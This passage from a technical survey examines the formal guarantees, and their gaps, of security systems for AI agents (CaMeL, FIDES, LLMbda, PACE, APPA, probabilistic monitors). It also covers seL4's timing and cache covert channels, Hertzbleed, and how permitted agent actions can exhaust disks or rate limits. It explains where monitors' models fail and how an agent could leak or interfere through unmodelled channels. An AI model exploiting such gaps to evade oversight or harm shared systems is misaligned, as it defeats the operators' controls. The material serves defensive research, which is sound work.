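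CaMeL, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, and FIDES, from Microsoft, combine labels with a design called the Dual LLM pattern. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the pattern keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context and gives it to a second model that can't call tools. In CaMeL, the planning model writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, records each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks each tool call against a policy (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

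*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and reports that CaMeL's creators call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. The paper also describes two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The labels inside the interpreter miss some of what a program reveals by not taking a branch. And when a plan fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter tries again, but nothing tracks the information that passes through that loop.

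Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that loop counts, errors and timing can reveal information without violating any CaMeL policy. They call for a machine-checked proof of noninterference. An attempt to prove this for the interpreter should fail at the first gap and so expose it. The attempt would not expose the retry loop unless the model included it.

FIDES does have a theorem. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, model a tool as a function that takes a shared datastore and some arguments, and returns an updated datastore and a result. Side effects are therefore updates to the datastore by definition. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two datastores have the same public contents, and let g be the total effect on the datastore of one particular sequence of steps. The property they prove is explicit secrecy: for every sequence the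 agent can follow,

d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

Suppose the datastore holds a secret number h and a public number l. A tool that copies h into l violates explicit secrecy, because two datastores that differ only in h end up with different values of l. Now suppose the agent reads h and uses it to choose between a tool that sets l to 0 and a tool that sets l to 1. On each path, the tool sets l to a constant, so explicit secrecy holds even though l now depends on h. Noninterference would forbid this because it also covers the effect of h on which path the agent takes.

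Costa and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker property. They argue that noninterference would in effect ban any tool call that may write public data after any call that may read secrets, and few useful assistants could work that way. Their model also excludes timing and network packet length. The flows it tracks seem to be the ones that matter most for prompt injection, since FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of such attacks.

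The labels in FIDES also depend on having a complete list of the variables each tool may write to. After each call, FIDES updates the labels of the variables on that list. If the tool also changes a variable that isn't listed, the variable keeps its old label, and later checks will rely on that label. The unlisted copying job in the toy system causes the same problem, with a number instead of a label.

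### Noninterference for agents that write code

Garby and colleagues prove the stronger property. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents that labels every value and the conversation with the language model. Their theorem covers every program in the language, including those the model writes while the agent is running. The proof is in Lean and applies to the same interpreter that calls the model.

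Stating the theorem took some care, because language models answer at random and programs may never finish. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of each observable outcome under two different secrets. Each may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program never finishes or that a policy check stops it. The theorem is that μ and ν are compatible, which means that there is some ω, with total probability at most 1, such that

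μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every outcome x.

For example, suppose that under one secret the agent answers A or B with probability 0.5 each, and under another it answers A with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes. These two distributions are compatible because the first can serve as ω. If instead the agent answers A with probability 0.9 under one secret and B with probability 0.9 under the other, ω would have to total at least 1.8, so the theorem rules this out.

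To find ω, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which skips any computation as soon as its label becomes secret and returns a dummy value instead. This version gives each outcome at least as much probability as the original does, and it produces the same distribution for both secrets, so that distribution is an ω for both.

The secret can still affect whether the program finishes. The difference between the two distributions, measured as half the sum of |μ(x) − ν(x)|, is at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing. In the first example, both are 0.25.

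The language also has an "endorse" operation, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. An agent may need it to pay a friend whose bank details are on a website. A second theorem shows that endorsing data never weakens the protection of secrets. Endorsing does weaken protection against planted instructions, by design. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent that was allowed to endorse data resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

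An outcome in this theorem consists of a final conversation and a final value, so it leaves out how long the run took and how much memory it used. The proof also treats the language model as a source of answers with fixed probabilities for each conversation, and treats the network request that fetches an answer as opaque.

The tools in the banking tests are pure functions on a simulated world. Garby and colleagues consider this acceptable because the agent cannot distinguish the simulation from real external effects. That argument is reasonable for what the agent can learn, but it doesn't carry over to other people using a real server. A payroll clerk, for example, may well notice if the agent's tools have filled the disk.

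### What counts as a tool's effect

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's plans before they run. It translates each plan into a finite-state machine, then uses a model checker, which examines every possible path through the machine, to test the plan against rules about order and timing. In one scenario, an agent that handles security alerts must get human approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers constructed for this scenario, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which checks one call at a time, caught one.

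The model over-approximates loops and branches, so it errs on the side of blocking. But Nikolaou and colleagues treat tool calls as "black boxes". Their formula allows the computer to be cut off only if the plan has already called the tool that requests approval, and their example of a safe plan requests approval and then cuts the computer off. The check therefore shows that the agent asked for approval, but whether anyone granted it depends on what happens inside the tool. They also leave facts that are unknown before the plan runs, such as who can currently read a file, to CaMeL's own checks. CaMeLoT reproduces 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for the AgentDojo tasks.

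*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines tool calls in a little more detail. It checks the effects declared in each tool's schema against what the user's request authorised. It also keeps a graph of how earlier data could have influenced the current call. A certificate shows that blocking certain links in the graph would separate secret or untrusted data from a dangerous effect. Both guarantees cover only what the schemas and the graph represent. Li and colleagues exclude effects that a tool does not expose, its internal calls, and writes that bypass the monitored adapters. They add that an observer may learn something from a refusal, and they prove no limit on how much.

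The full theorem does not cover the tested version of PACE. That version can restore a call that the graph check blocked if the effect check accepts it, and the separation may then be lost. The experiments suggest that PACE allows this because agents complete few tasks with the graph check alone. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks with one model, an undefended agent completed 76.8%, an agent with only the graph check completed 13.6%, and the tested version completed 67.2%. A strict monitor that follows every recorded route finds an objectionable one leading to most useful actions.

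Even with a correct schema, fidelity fails if the monitor receives no report that an action succeeded. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that labels data and keeps a log of effects, and proves, for example, that one approval cannot authorise later calls. But the monitor logs an effect only when a tool reports success. If a payment goes through but the connection drops before the report arrives, the log will not contain the payment, and a rule meant to allow only one payment will allow a second.

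Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest checking the outcome with the outside service, or attaching an identifier to each request so that the service can recognise a repeat. They exclude covert timing channels and faulty tool implementations.

Probabilities can account for classifier errors, but they may not cover everything a model leaves out. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes an upper limit on the probability that an action breaks a policy, even when the errors of different classifiers are correlated in unknown ways. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of being confidential and another a 25% chance. A monitor that ignores anything below 50% would let an agent send both. But the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%, if the two are never both confidential,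 so a monitor that caps the combined risk at 50% would block the action.

This deals with uncertainty about facts that the model mentions. The calculation includes no probability for a route that the model omits, so it in effect treats that route as impossible. The limit also depends on the assumptions that an attacker cannot bypass the monitor and cannot change how often the tools fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say that validating the second assumption is outside the scope of their work.

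### The exclusions side by side

| System | Theorem or check | Boundary | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow, Moon and Varshney | Every modeled event obeys the policy, whatever the AI chooses | Typed actions and boundary events | Effects that bypass the interface; concurrency, timing, kernel and hardware |
| CaMeL, as Garby and colleagues and Tallam and Miller describe it | No soundness theorem; policy checks at run time | Tool calls from the interpreter | The retry loop; leaks through loop counts, errors and timing |
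| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | Explicit secrecy | Tools as functions on a datastore | Information in the choice and order of calls; timing and packet length |
| LLMbda, Garby and colleagues | Noninterference, apart from whether a run finishes | Labelled values and conversations | Anything absent from the final value and conversation; real tools |
| CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues | The plan's model satisfies rules about order | The plan, before it runs | The inside of tools; facts known only at run time |
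| PACE, Li and colleagues | Separation of recorded routes; authority for declared effects | Each call, just before it runs | Undeclared effects, calls inside tools, writes that bypass adapters, refusals |
| APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues | No release against policy without an approval for that exact call | Tool calls and their results | Covert timing, faulty tools, successes that no tool reported |
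| Probabilistic monitor, Solko-Breslin and colleagues | An upper limit on the probability of a violation | Proposed tool calls | Bypassing the monitor; attackers who change failure rates |

Most of these exclusions concern effects that occur after a request leaves the checked software, or in the layers beneath that software while it runs. Each system models a tool as an event, a function, a schema or a contract. The model covers what the tool is supposed to change, and most of the exclusions are other consequences of running the tool on a real machine. The leaks through refusals and through the choice of calls, however, arise at the boundary of the checked software. A designer could model these leaks, but preventing them would rule out much of what the agent is for.

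The systems make similar assumptions, so combining them may add less protection than expected. For example, if a file-conversion tool leaves a temporary copy in a shared folder but its description omits this, FIDES, PACE and APPA could all approve the call because they rely on the same description. A sandbox that denies the tool access to the shared folder would help, because it doesn't depend on that description.

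The benchmarks cannot show how often such omissions matter. In the banking tests, for example, a transfer changes only a simulated account, so a description of the transfer tool that was incomplete for a real bank would still pass every test.

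## How do timing and shared processor hardware escape a proof?

Several of the agent systems above exclude timing from their theorems, as do the proofs of seL4, the verified kernel with which Moon and Varshney compare their own exclusions. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. seL4 is small, but Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, put its proofs at well over a million lines, so its gaps are unlikely to come from lack of effort.

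### What the 2013 theorem covers

seL4 can divide a machine into partitions, each with its own programs and memory. An agent might run in one partition and the payroll program in another. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved that the kernel enforces a form of noninterference between partitions. A secret in one partition must make no difference to what another partition sees, unless the policy allows information to flow from the first to the second. The policy can also let information flow from A to B and from B to C but not straight from A to C, which suits an agent that may reach the network only through a filter.

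The theorem applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. It assumes that all the programs are malicious and working together, so it requires no trust in the agent. It covers storage channels, in which one partition influences another through values left in memory, processor registers or the kernel's own data. It also covers logical time, which is roughly the order of events and the count of timer ticks. It doesn't cover how long anything takes between ticks; *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) says the verification "has no concept of time".

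The proof revealed storage channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One involved capabilities, which are tokens that give a program access to an object in the kernel. When a program deletes a capability, seL4 also deletes the object, but only if no other capability to it remains, so the result depends on what other partitions hold. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, so that no program can delete the last one.

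They also dealt with the refinement paradox by removing from the kernel's specification every open choice whose outcome a program could see, an approach Jaeger and Hardin considered impractical. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

Even a storage channel can escape a proof if the model omits the place where the value is stored. Murray and colleagues imagine moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads or clears. One partition could leave data there for the next to read, and the proof might still succeed.

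### The published assumptions

The developers list what they take for granted in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- The kernel's assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the caches and the address-translation hardware correctly, so that they don't affect its behaviour.
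- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a proper starting state.
- Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The developers proved conditions that justify this, but no machine checked that they had thought of all the necessary conditions.
- No device, such as a network card, writes directly to memory, or any device that does so behaves properly.
- The model of the hardware captures every relevant information channel.

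The seL4 Foundation says of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." It explains that the confidentiality theorem is still valid, but that its conclusion holds only for channels in the model. A newer confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors also depends on the listed assumptions, according to the Foundation.

### How a cache carries a signal

In 1973, Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to stop a service from leaking its client's secrets. For example, an agent may need to read salaries to check them, and the company wants to be sure it can't pass them on. Lampson also introduced the idea of a covert channel, a flow of information through a mechanism that nobody intended for communication. Buckley and colleagues call a covert channel a side channel if an attacker can use it to extract the secret from an innocent program. Other covert channels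 need a program on the inside that leaks on purpose.

A processor's cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data, makes a good covert channel. The cache affects how quickly programs read data but not what they read, so the instruction set architecture, the description of a processor that programmers rely on, leaves it out. Most models built on that description leave it out too.

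Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *The Last Mile*, measured such channels on seL4. Two programs with no memory in common took turns on one processor core:

1. The receiver touches every block of a large array, which fills the cache with its own data.
2. The sender touches some of its own blocks. Each block can go only in certain places in the cache, so loading it may push out one of the receiver's blocks.
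3. The receiver goes through its array again and counts how many blocks it reaches before its time slice ends. Missing blocks take longer to load, so the more blocks the sender pushed out, the lower the count.

On the Exynos4412, a Samsung processor from 2012, the receiver reached about 20,000 blocks when the sender had pushed out 8,000. Each count conveyed about 7 bits, and the receiver made 333 counts a second. The measured rate was 2,400 bits per second.

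The receiver needs some kind of clock to do this. In the experiment, the kernel supplied one by accident, because it switched programs at precise intervals.

Cock and colleagues tried two defences. Cache colouring gives the two programs memory that maps to different parts of the cache. Instruction-based scheduling switches programs after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so the switch no longer works as a clock. It helps only if the receiver has no other clock. These are the measured rates on ARM processors, in bits per second:

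| Processor | Released | No defence | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31 | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| DM3730 | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358 | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| iMX.6 | 2011 | 2,100 | – | 12 |
| Exynos4412 | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

Both defences were less effective on the more complex processors. Part of the remaining signal on the Exynos came from another shared component, which stores recent address translations. Clearing it at every switch reduced the leak from 27 to 25 bits per second. Sampling error could explain at most 13 of those 25 bits per second, and the researchers could not find the source of the rest. At 25 bits per second, a program could leak a 1,024-bit encryption key in about 41 seconds.

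They also found a previously unreported channel. On one processor, the counter that programs use to count clock cycles seemed to miss a cycle whenever the processor mispredicted a branch. A sender could use this to transmit 1,100 bits per second.

The sender and receiver in these tests were built to communicate, so the rates are what a malicious pair could achieve. An ordinary payroll program would presumably leak much less. An agent that is allowed to send email doesn't need the cache to leak information. Heiser, Murray and Klein make a similar point in *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention* about cloud customers, whose malicious programs could signal to the outside world by varying their network traffic.

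### When timing changes protected state

None of these experiments changed the receiver's files. The seL4 Foundation notes that the assumption about information channels applies only to the confidentiality proof. The integrity proof shows that the running program's capabilities authorise every change to the system's state. An agent that slows the payroll program down has not gained permission to write to its files. However, physical faults such as Rowhammer, in which repeated memory accesses flip nearby bits, violate the assumption that the hardware works.

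Timing can change protected state only if another process can write to that state and what that process writes depends on when or how fast it runs. If no other process can write to the payroll files, they will stay the same however much the agent slows the machine.

For a case where timing does matter, suppose the agent and the payroll program alternate in 10-millisecond time slices. The agent runs from 0 to 10 ms and the payroll program from 10 to 20 ms. The protected number p is a payment of 2,000. The payroll program needs 9.9 ms to check the payment and must finish by the bank's cutoff at 20 ms. If the check finishes late, the program cancels the payment by setting p to 0.

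Normally the check runs from 10.0 to 19.9 ms, and p stays at 2,000. But Murray and colleagues report that a partition on their version of seL4 could overrun its slice. The kernel generally ignored the timer while handling a program's request, so a request made just before a slice ended delayed the switch. Suppose the agent makes a request at 9.95 ms that takes 0.25 ms. The payroll program then starts at 10.2 ms and cannot finish before 20.1 ms, so it sets p to 0.

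The agent's request did not write to p, so its frame condition holds. The integrity theorem also holds, because the payroll program was authorised to write to p. But p would still be 2,000 if the agent had done nothing.

Adding a timeout to the model may not be enough to reveal the problem. If the modeller lets the payroll program either finish or time out, without specifying which, the refinement paradox can hide the agent's influence, as it did with the copying job. To catch that influence, the model has to include how the agent's request affects when the payroll program starts.

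A race works the same way. If two programs write to p and the later write wins, an agent that can delay one of them can decide which write wins.

Murray and colleagues suggest refusing kernel requests near the end of a slice, which would require a reliable upper bound on how long a request can take. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes work to redo the analysis that provides such bounds. A simpler fix in this example would be to give the payroll program more than 0.1 ms to spare.

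### Constant-time proofs

An attacker may be able to learn secrets from cryptographic code by timing it from across a network. Cryptographers usually defend against this with constant-time programming, which means writing code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets. In *Granite* (2026), a method for verifying processors, the constant-time policy assumes that a running program reveals only three things: the memory addresses it accesses, the conditions on which it branches, and the arguments of instructions whose duration varies.

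Let L(x, k) be the sequence of these revealed values when the program runs on public input x and secret k. The program is constant-time if

L(x, k) = L(x, k′) for every x and all secrets k and k′.

This is noninterference, with L as the output. But an attacker measures the actual running time, T(x, k). For the proof to protect the secret, the processor must also satisfy

L(x, k) = L(x, k′) implies T(x, k) = T(x, k′),

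when it starts in the same condition both times.

*Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication instruction on the ARM Cortex-M3 that takes longer for some numbers than for others. If the proof assumes the instruction always takes the same time, L omits the numbers being multiplied and the theorem does not cover the leak.

A leakage contract makes the requirement on the processor explicit. It specifies, at the level of instructions, what information a program may leak, as *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) explains. Programmers can then prove that their code reveals no secrets under the contract, while hardware engineers prove that the processor reveals nothing more than the contract allows. These processor proofs also rely on models. For example, the model in *SCHERI* (2026), a secure processor design,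 does not handle programs that modify their own code, so the proof assumes that no memory is both writable and executable.

### Hertzbleed

*Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that constant-time code can leak even when every instruction takes a fixed number of clock cycles, because the length of a cycle can depend on the data.

A processor uses different amounts of power to process different data. When a modern processor reaches its power or temperature limit, it lowers its clock frequency. A computation of 4.3 billion cycles takes 1 second at 4.3 GHz but about 0.98 seconds at 4.4 GHz. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues repeatedly ran the same instruction on an Intel processor and changed only its input. The processor alternated between those two frequencies, and the more 1s the input contained, the more time it spent at the lower one.

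They used this to attack SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys. They sent a server specially chosen messages that could make the calculation get stuck on zeros, depending on a single bit of the secret key. When it did, the processor used less power, ran at a higher frequency and finished sooner. By repeating this, they recovered the whole key over a network, in 36 hours from Cloudflare's implementation and 89 hours from Microsoft's.

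The developers had written both implementations to be constant-time. A formal proof that L doesn't depend on the key would not have prevented the attack, because L does not include the processor's frequency. A proof about the processor would not have prevented it either if the proof covered only cycle counts.

According to the researchers' Hertzbleed website, last updated in May 2023, Intel has said that all its processors are affected, and AMD has said that several of its processors are. Neither company planned a fix in microcode, the processor's own updatable code, though Intel published guidance for programmers. Cloudflare and Microsoft added a check on incoming messages, which slowed this step of SIKE by 5% and 11% respectively. SIKE is now obsolete because mathematicians broke it with an unrelated attack. But by 2023 the researchers had extended Hertzbleed to other cryptographic methods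 and to stealing pixels from web pages in Chrome.

Turning off the processor's frequency boost usually stops the leak, but makes the machine much slower. On some configurations the frequency may still vary with the data. *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022) points out that hiding the processor's power readings from programs doesn't help, because the attacker only needs to measure time.

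The problem has persisted. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes a similar attack on lattice-based encryption that recovered partial information about intermediate values. *GATEBLEED* (2025) reports a separate timing channel in an on-core matrix accelerator that powers down when idle. Fixing the processor's frequency does not close this channel. Constant-time code would require much more computation here. A language model that normally uses 2 of its 16 expert subnetworks for each input would have to run all 16 and discard most of the results.

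### Time protection

Constant-time programming protects one program at a time and depends on its author's cooperation, so it cannot stop an agent that leaks on purpose. Time protection, which Ge and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead makes the operating system responsible for preventing timing leaks. Heiser and colleagues define it as a set of mechanisms that prevent activity in one security domain from affecting how fast another runs. A security domain is a group of programs that the policy treats as a unit, much like a partition.

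Each resource that affects speed must be divided between the domains, or else reset before the next domain uses it. Cache colouring can divide the larger caches outside the processor core. The components within the core are too small to divide or use addresses that the operating system doesn't control, so it has to reset them. Sison, Buckley and colleagues, in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, model a switch between domains as follows:

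1. Clear the parts of the outer caches that correspond to the operating system's shared data.
2. Clear everything in the core that could affect timing.
3. Make the next domain the current one.
4. Wait until a fixed time.

The wait is necessary because clearing a cache takes longer when it holds more modified data. Without it, the delay in starting the next domain could leak information to that domain.

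The proof doesn't require knowing how long any instruction takes. Let m be all the hardware state that affects speed, and let f(m) be the time the next step takes. The function f may be unknown outside the manufacturer, but if the operating system resets m to the same value m₀ in two runs, the next step takes f(m₀) in both. This turns a question about time into one about stored values, which existing proof methods can handle.

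Nobody knows the exact order in which a processor accesses memory, so Buckley and colleagues replace the exact sequence with the set of all addresses a domain might touch and reason about every possible sequence of accesses within that set. This over-approximation avoids the refinement paradox because the argument doesn't depend on which sequence the real processor follows.

All this depends on a contract with the hardware. Its basic assumptions, according to Heiser and colleagues, are that the processor provides ways to divide or reset the relevant state, that these work correctly, and that they account for all the state that influences execution time. The last is a completeness assumption like Reiter's.

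Hertzbleed suggests that assumption may be hard to satisfy. A processor's temperature affects its speed, and no instruction resets the temperature. Buckley and colleagues exclude temperature and power on the grounds that exploiting them generally requires physical access or proximity, but Hertzbleed works remotely. They also assume a single processor core, because cores that share a connection to memory can signal to each other by using up its bandwidth.

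Mainstream processors don't meet even the rest of the contract. Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors his group evaluated had no way to clear many of the core's components. An experimental processor based on the open RISC-V design now provides the missing features, including an instruction that clears the core's state and waits until a set time.

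Sison, Buckley and colleagues first gave a machine-checked definition of time protection and proved it for a generic model of an operating system. Buckley and colleagues then proved a result, intended for seL4, that time protection holds if there is a secure model of the kernel that tracks the addresses the kernel accesses and if the hardware satisfies the contract.

That model of the kernel was difficult to supply. At first the group recorded the set of touched addresses as it changed, but many of seL4's existing proofs rely on nothing changing. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, counted more than 685 places where those proofs were still broken after the group had repaired others. The new approach is to choose a fixed set in advance and prove that the kernel's references never point outside it. In September 2026 the group was still working on this proof for the abstract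 model of seL4 and on carrying it down to the C code.

These proofs also concern domains that are completely isolated from each other, but an agent usually has to deliver its results to someone. Suppose the payroll program may pass data to the agent through shared memory, but nothing may flow back. When the agent reads the data, it changes the cache's contents, which the payroll program can detect from its own speed. Sison reports that copying the data between separate areas of memory removed the channel, with an overhead of about 19–34% per page. His group is now building a faster version with the new hardware but has not yet verified it.

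## Can a permitted action do harm by using up or disturbing what others share?

An agent can harm another program without touching its data by using up something the program needs, such as disk space, memory, money or a request quota (a limit on how often a customer may use a service). An operating system can't clear a disk before the next program runs, as it can a cache, because the disk holds things people want to keep.

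### Filling a disk in 28 hours

Suppose an agent may look up sales figures on the server that holds the payroll files. Each lookup only reads, but the server adds a 2 KB entry to its log. At 100 lookups a second, the log grows by 200 KB a second. If the disk has 20 GB free, it is full after

20,000,000 KB ÷ 200 KB per second = 100,000 seconds,

which is about 28 hours, or 10 million lookups. An agent that consults a language model before each lookup is too slow to do this alone. A script written by the agent could do it, and so could a few hundred agents working at once.

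Then the payroll program tries to record a pay rise in the protected file, but the disk is full. If the program saves by writing a new copy and replacing the old file only when the copy is complete, it can't finish the copy, so the old file stays and the pay rise is missing. If it adds a record to the end of the existing file, it may run out of space partway through and leave half a record.

Comparing the payroll file before and after the careful program runs shows no side effect, but comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the program had done nothing shows that a pay rise is missing.

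### Why a proof about each call misses this

Let d be the free space in KB and p the contents of the payroll file. While there is room for the log entry, a lookup takes the state (d, p) to (d′, p′), where

d′ = d − 2 and p′ = p.

The payroll program has an action save(v), which needs 5 KB of free space to work in:

p′ = v if d ≥ 5, and p′ = p otherwise.

The frame condition for a lookup, p′ = p, holds for one lookup and for ten million in a row. This model includes the disk, and the proof still succeeds because no lookup changes p.

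As with the copying job, the harm shows up only in a theorem about sequences of actions, and here the sequences must include other people's actions. If d starts at 20,000,000, p keeps its old contents when save(v) follows ten million lookups, whereas save(v) alone puts v in p. The agent therefore interferes with anyone who reads the payroll file.

A model without d hides even that. There, save(v) always succeeds, so removing the lookups makes no difference and noninterference holds. The missing state change is a failed save by the payroll program, which isn't one of the agent's actions, so an engineer could describe all the agent's tools correctly, including the log entries, and still miss it.

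Modellers have good reasons for leaving out memory limits, as Reynolds did with addresses and Goguen and Meseguer did with storage. If memory can run out, every command that requests memory needs a second outcome for failure. Limits also undermine the frame rule, which lets us reason about a command using only the memory it touches. Suppose a command requests 60 cells on a machine that has 100. It gets them if the memory is empty, but if payroll data already fill 50 cells, it gets an error, even though it never touches the payroll cells. The frame rule would wrongly imply that it still gets its 60 cells, a problem that modellers avoid by assuming infinite memory.

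Plain noninterference is too strict for a shared disk. An agent that can write without limit always violates it, yet most people would let the agent use some of the space. They want a guarantee closer to "save(v) works as long as the agent has made fewer than 9 million lookups". Spending also needs a limit on the total. If an agent may place any order under $50, 200 permitted orders can cost almost $10,000.

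### Logics that count resources

We can state and prove limits like these in some versions of separation logic, which treat the right to use a resource as something a program owns, as it owns memory cells. Atkey (2011), in *Amortised Resource Analysis with Separation Logic*, added this to separation logic by attaching consumable resources to the elements of data structures. For example, if every employee record carries a credit for 2 KB, a program that logs one entry per record has enough credit for its log however many employees there are.

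Write $n for a credit of n KB. Credits add up, so $(m + n) means the same as $m ∗ $n, where ∗ is separation logic's stronger "and". Each lookup requires $2 and uses it up. At the start, the free disk space is worth $20,000,000, which we can divide between the two programs:

$20,000,000 = $15,000,000 ∗ $5,000,000.

The agent gets the first part and the payroll program gets the second. By the frame rule, nothing the agent does with its own share affects the other share, so the payroll program always has room to save. The agent's share is enough for 7.5 million lookups, which take about 21 hours at 100 a second, and there is no valid proof for the next one.

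A computer can do most of this bookkeeping. *Verifying Asymptotic Time Complexity of Imperative Programs in Isabelle* (2018) describes a method for reasoning about time credits, each of which allows one step of computation. Suppose the proof has established P ∗ $T, and the next command requires P′ ∗ $T′. The prover finds P′ within P, proves that T ≥ T′, applies the frame rule and carries the remaining credits forward. The method can show, for instance, that a sorting program runs within a stated time.

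Credits give an upper limit on what a program uses. *A cost-aware logical framework* (2021) describes their counterpart, time receipts, which show that a computation has taken at least a certain amount of time. Receipts can be used to prove that a catastrophe won't happen until a long time has passed. In the disk example, a similar argument shows that the log can't fill the disk in fewer than ten million lookups. Converting that to a minimum of 28 hours requires a maximum lookup rate, which depends on the server and the number of agents using it.

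Memory use is harder to count than the size of a log that only grows, because programs also free memory. Many languages use a garbage collector, which reclaims memory the program can no longer reach. The proof can then recover a credit only by showing that nothing still refers to that memory. *Context-Aware Separation Logic* (2023) describes a logic that does this by tracking the addresses that the program's current variables refer to.

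Parallel programs need two counts of their steps. *A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits* (2026) has separate credits for work, which is the total number of steps, and span, which is the length of the longest chain in which each step must wait for the one before it. If a thousand agents run in parallel and each makes 10,000 lookups in a row, the span is 10,000 lookups but the work is ten million, and the log grows with the work.

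These credits exist only in the proof, and nothing on the server sets the space aside. If a program outside the proof fills the disk with video files, the payroll program still has $5,000,000 in credits in the proof but has nowhere to write. The modeller also has to assign the right number of credits to each action. If the log records the full text of each request, an agent can make an entry much longer than 2 KB by sending a long request. Many file systems also allow only a fixed number of files, so a disk can reach that limit while it still has free space.

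### What "safe" means on the web

Under the web standard RFC 9110, a method (a kind of web request) is safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so the client neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. GET, which agents often use to fetch web pages, is safe in this sense, and so are HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE. A designer might reasonably assume that fetching a page is harmless, and the standard seems to support this.

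But the standard explicitly allows safe requests to have side effects, even harmful ones. One example is the log described above. Most servers log every request, and a request still counts as safe even though the log might fill the storage and make the server fail. Another example is that following an advertisement often charges an advertising account, so an agent that only reads can spend somebody else's money.

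Under RFC 9110, a client isn't accountable for additional behaviour it didn't request, so "safe" is mainly a rule about responsibility. The standard also says that reasonable use of a safe method isn't expected to cause harm or an unusual burden, but it doesn't define how many requests are reasonable.

Under the HTTP standard, a method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. All safe methods, including GET, are idempotent. The standard also lets a server log each request separately, so ten million identical GET requests can add 20 GB to the log while having the same intended effect as one.

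MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, notes that servers may log safe requests or keep statistics. Answering a request takes work whether or not it changes anything, so a client that requests no change may still create an unnecessary load for the server, though the page suggests it won't.

A request that uses a safe method can also change data if the website's owner allows it. RFC 9110 requires the owner to disable an address like "page?do=delete" if fetching it deletes a page, but an agent can't tell from outside whether the owner has done so. A website can also keep the text of a request. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and that the text of their database queries, along with someone's access key, ended up in a log that anyone could read.

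### Effects that start beyond the agent's boundary

A request can directly produce a log entry. On a shared service, it can also set off work by other programs, which the agent never sees and which may run under different permissions.

The clearest case is a permitted action that triggers other jobs. On GitHub, where programmers store and review code, a pull request is a proposal to merge a change into a project. GitHub's technology chief, Vlad Fedorov, explained in April 2026 that a single pull request can involve code storage, permission checks, automated tests, search, notifications, background jobs, caches, databases and webhooks, which are messages that GitHub sends to other companies' servers when something happens. A model of the action "open a pull request" might leave out all of these and include only the pull request.

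The parts of a shared system affect one another. Fedorov describes how, at large scale, queues lengthen, search indexes fall behind, and one slow component affects several products. Retries make this worse. If every client retries a failed request three times, a complete failure quadruples traffic when the service is least able to handle it.

Reading can change a web service's cache, as it does a processor's. According to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, a request for an article that nobody has requested for a while travels to the core data center, and a regional data center keeps a copy of the page for the next reader. People tend to read similar things, so most of their requests need only the regional copy. Crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk, also visit unpopular pages, and those requests take far more resources to serve.

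Rate limits protect against this kind of load, but they can become a channel themselves. Suppose the agent and the payroll program use the same account at a bank, and the bank accepts 1,000 requests an hour from each account. If the agent checks exchange rates 1,000 times in the first ten minutes, the payroll program can't submit any payments for the next fifty. The agent has only read data, and every request was within the limit. People with separate accounts can also be blocked. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), a block that Wikimedia engineers hastily applied during a crawler attack in January also rejected a user whose program made two requests an hour. That March, Tweed's *New global API rate limits* (2026) announced limits across all of Wikimedia's programming interfaces because growing numbers of automated requests were putting an unsustainable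 load on its systems.

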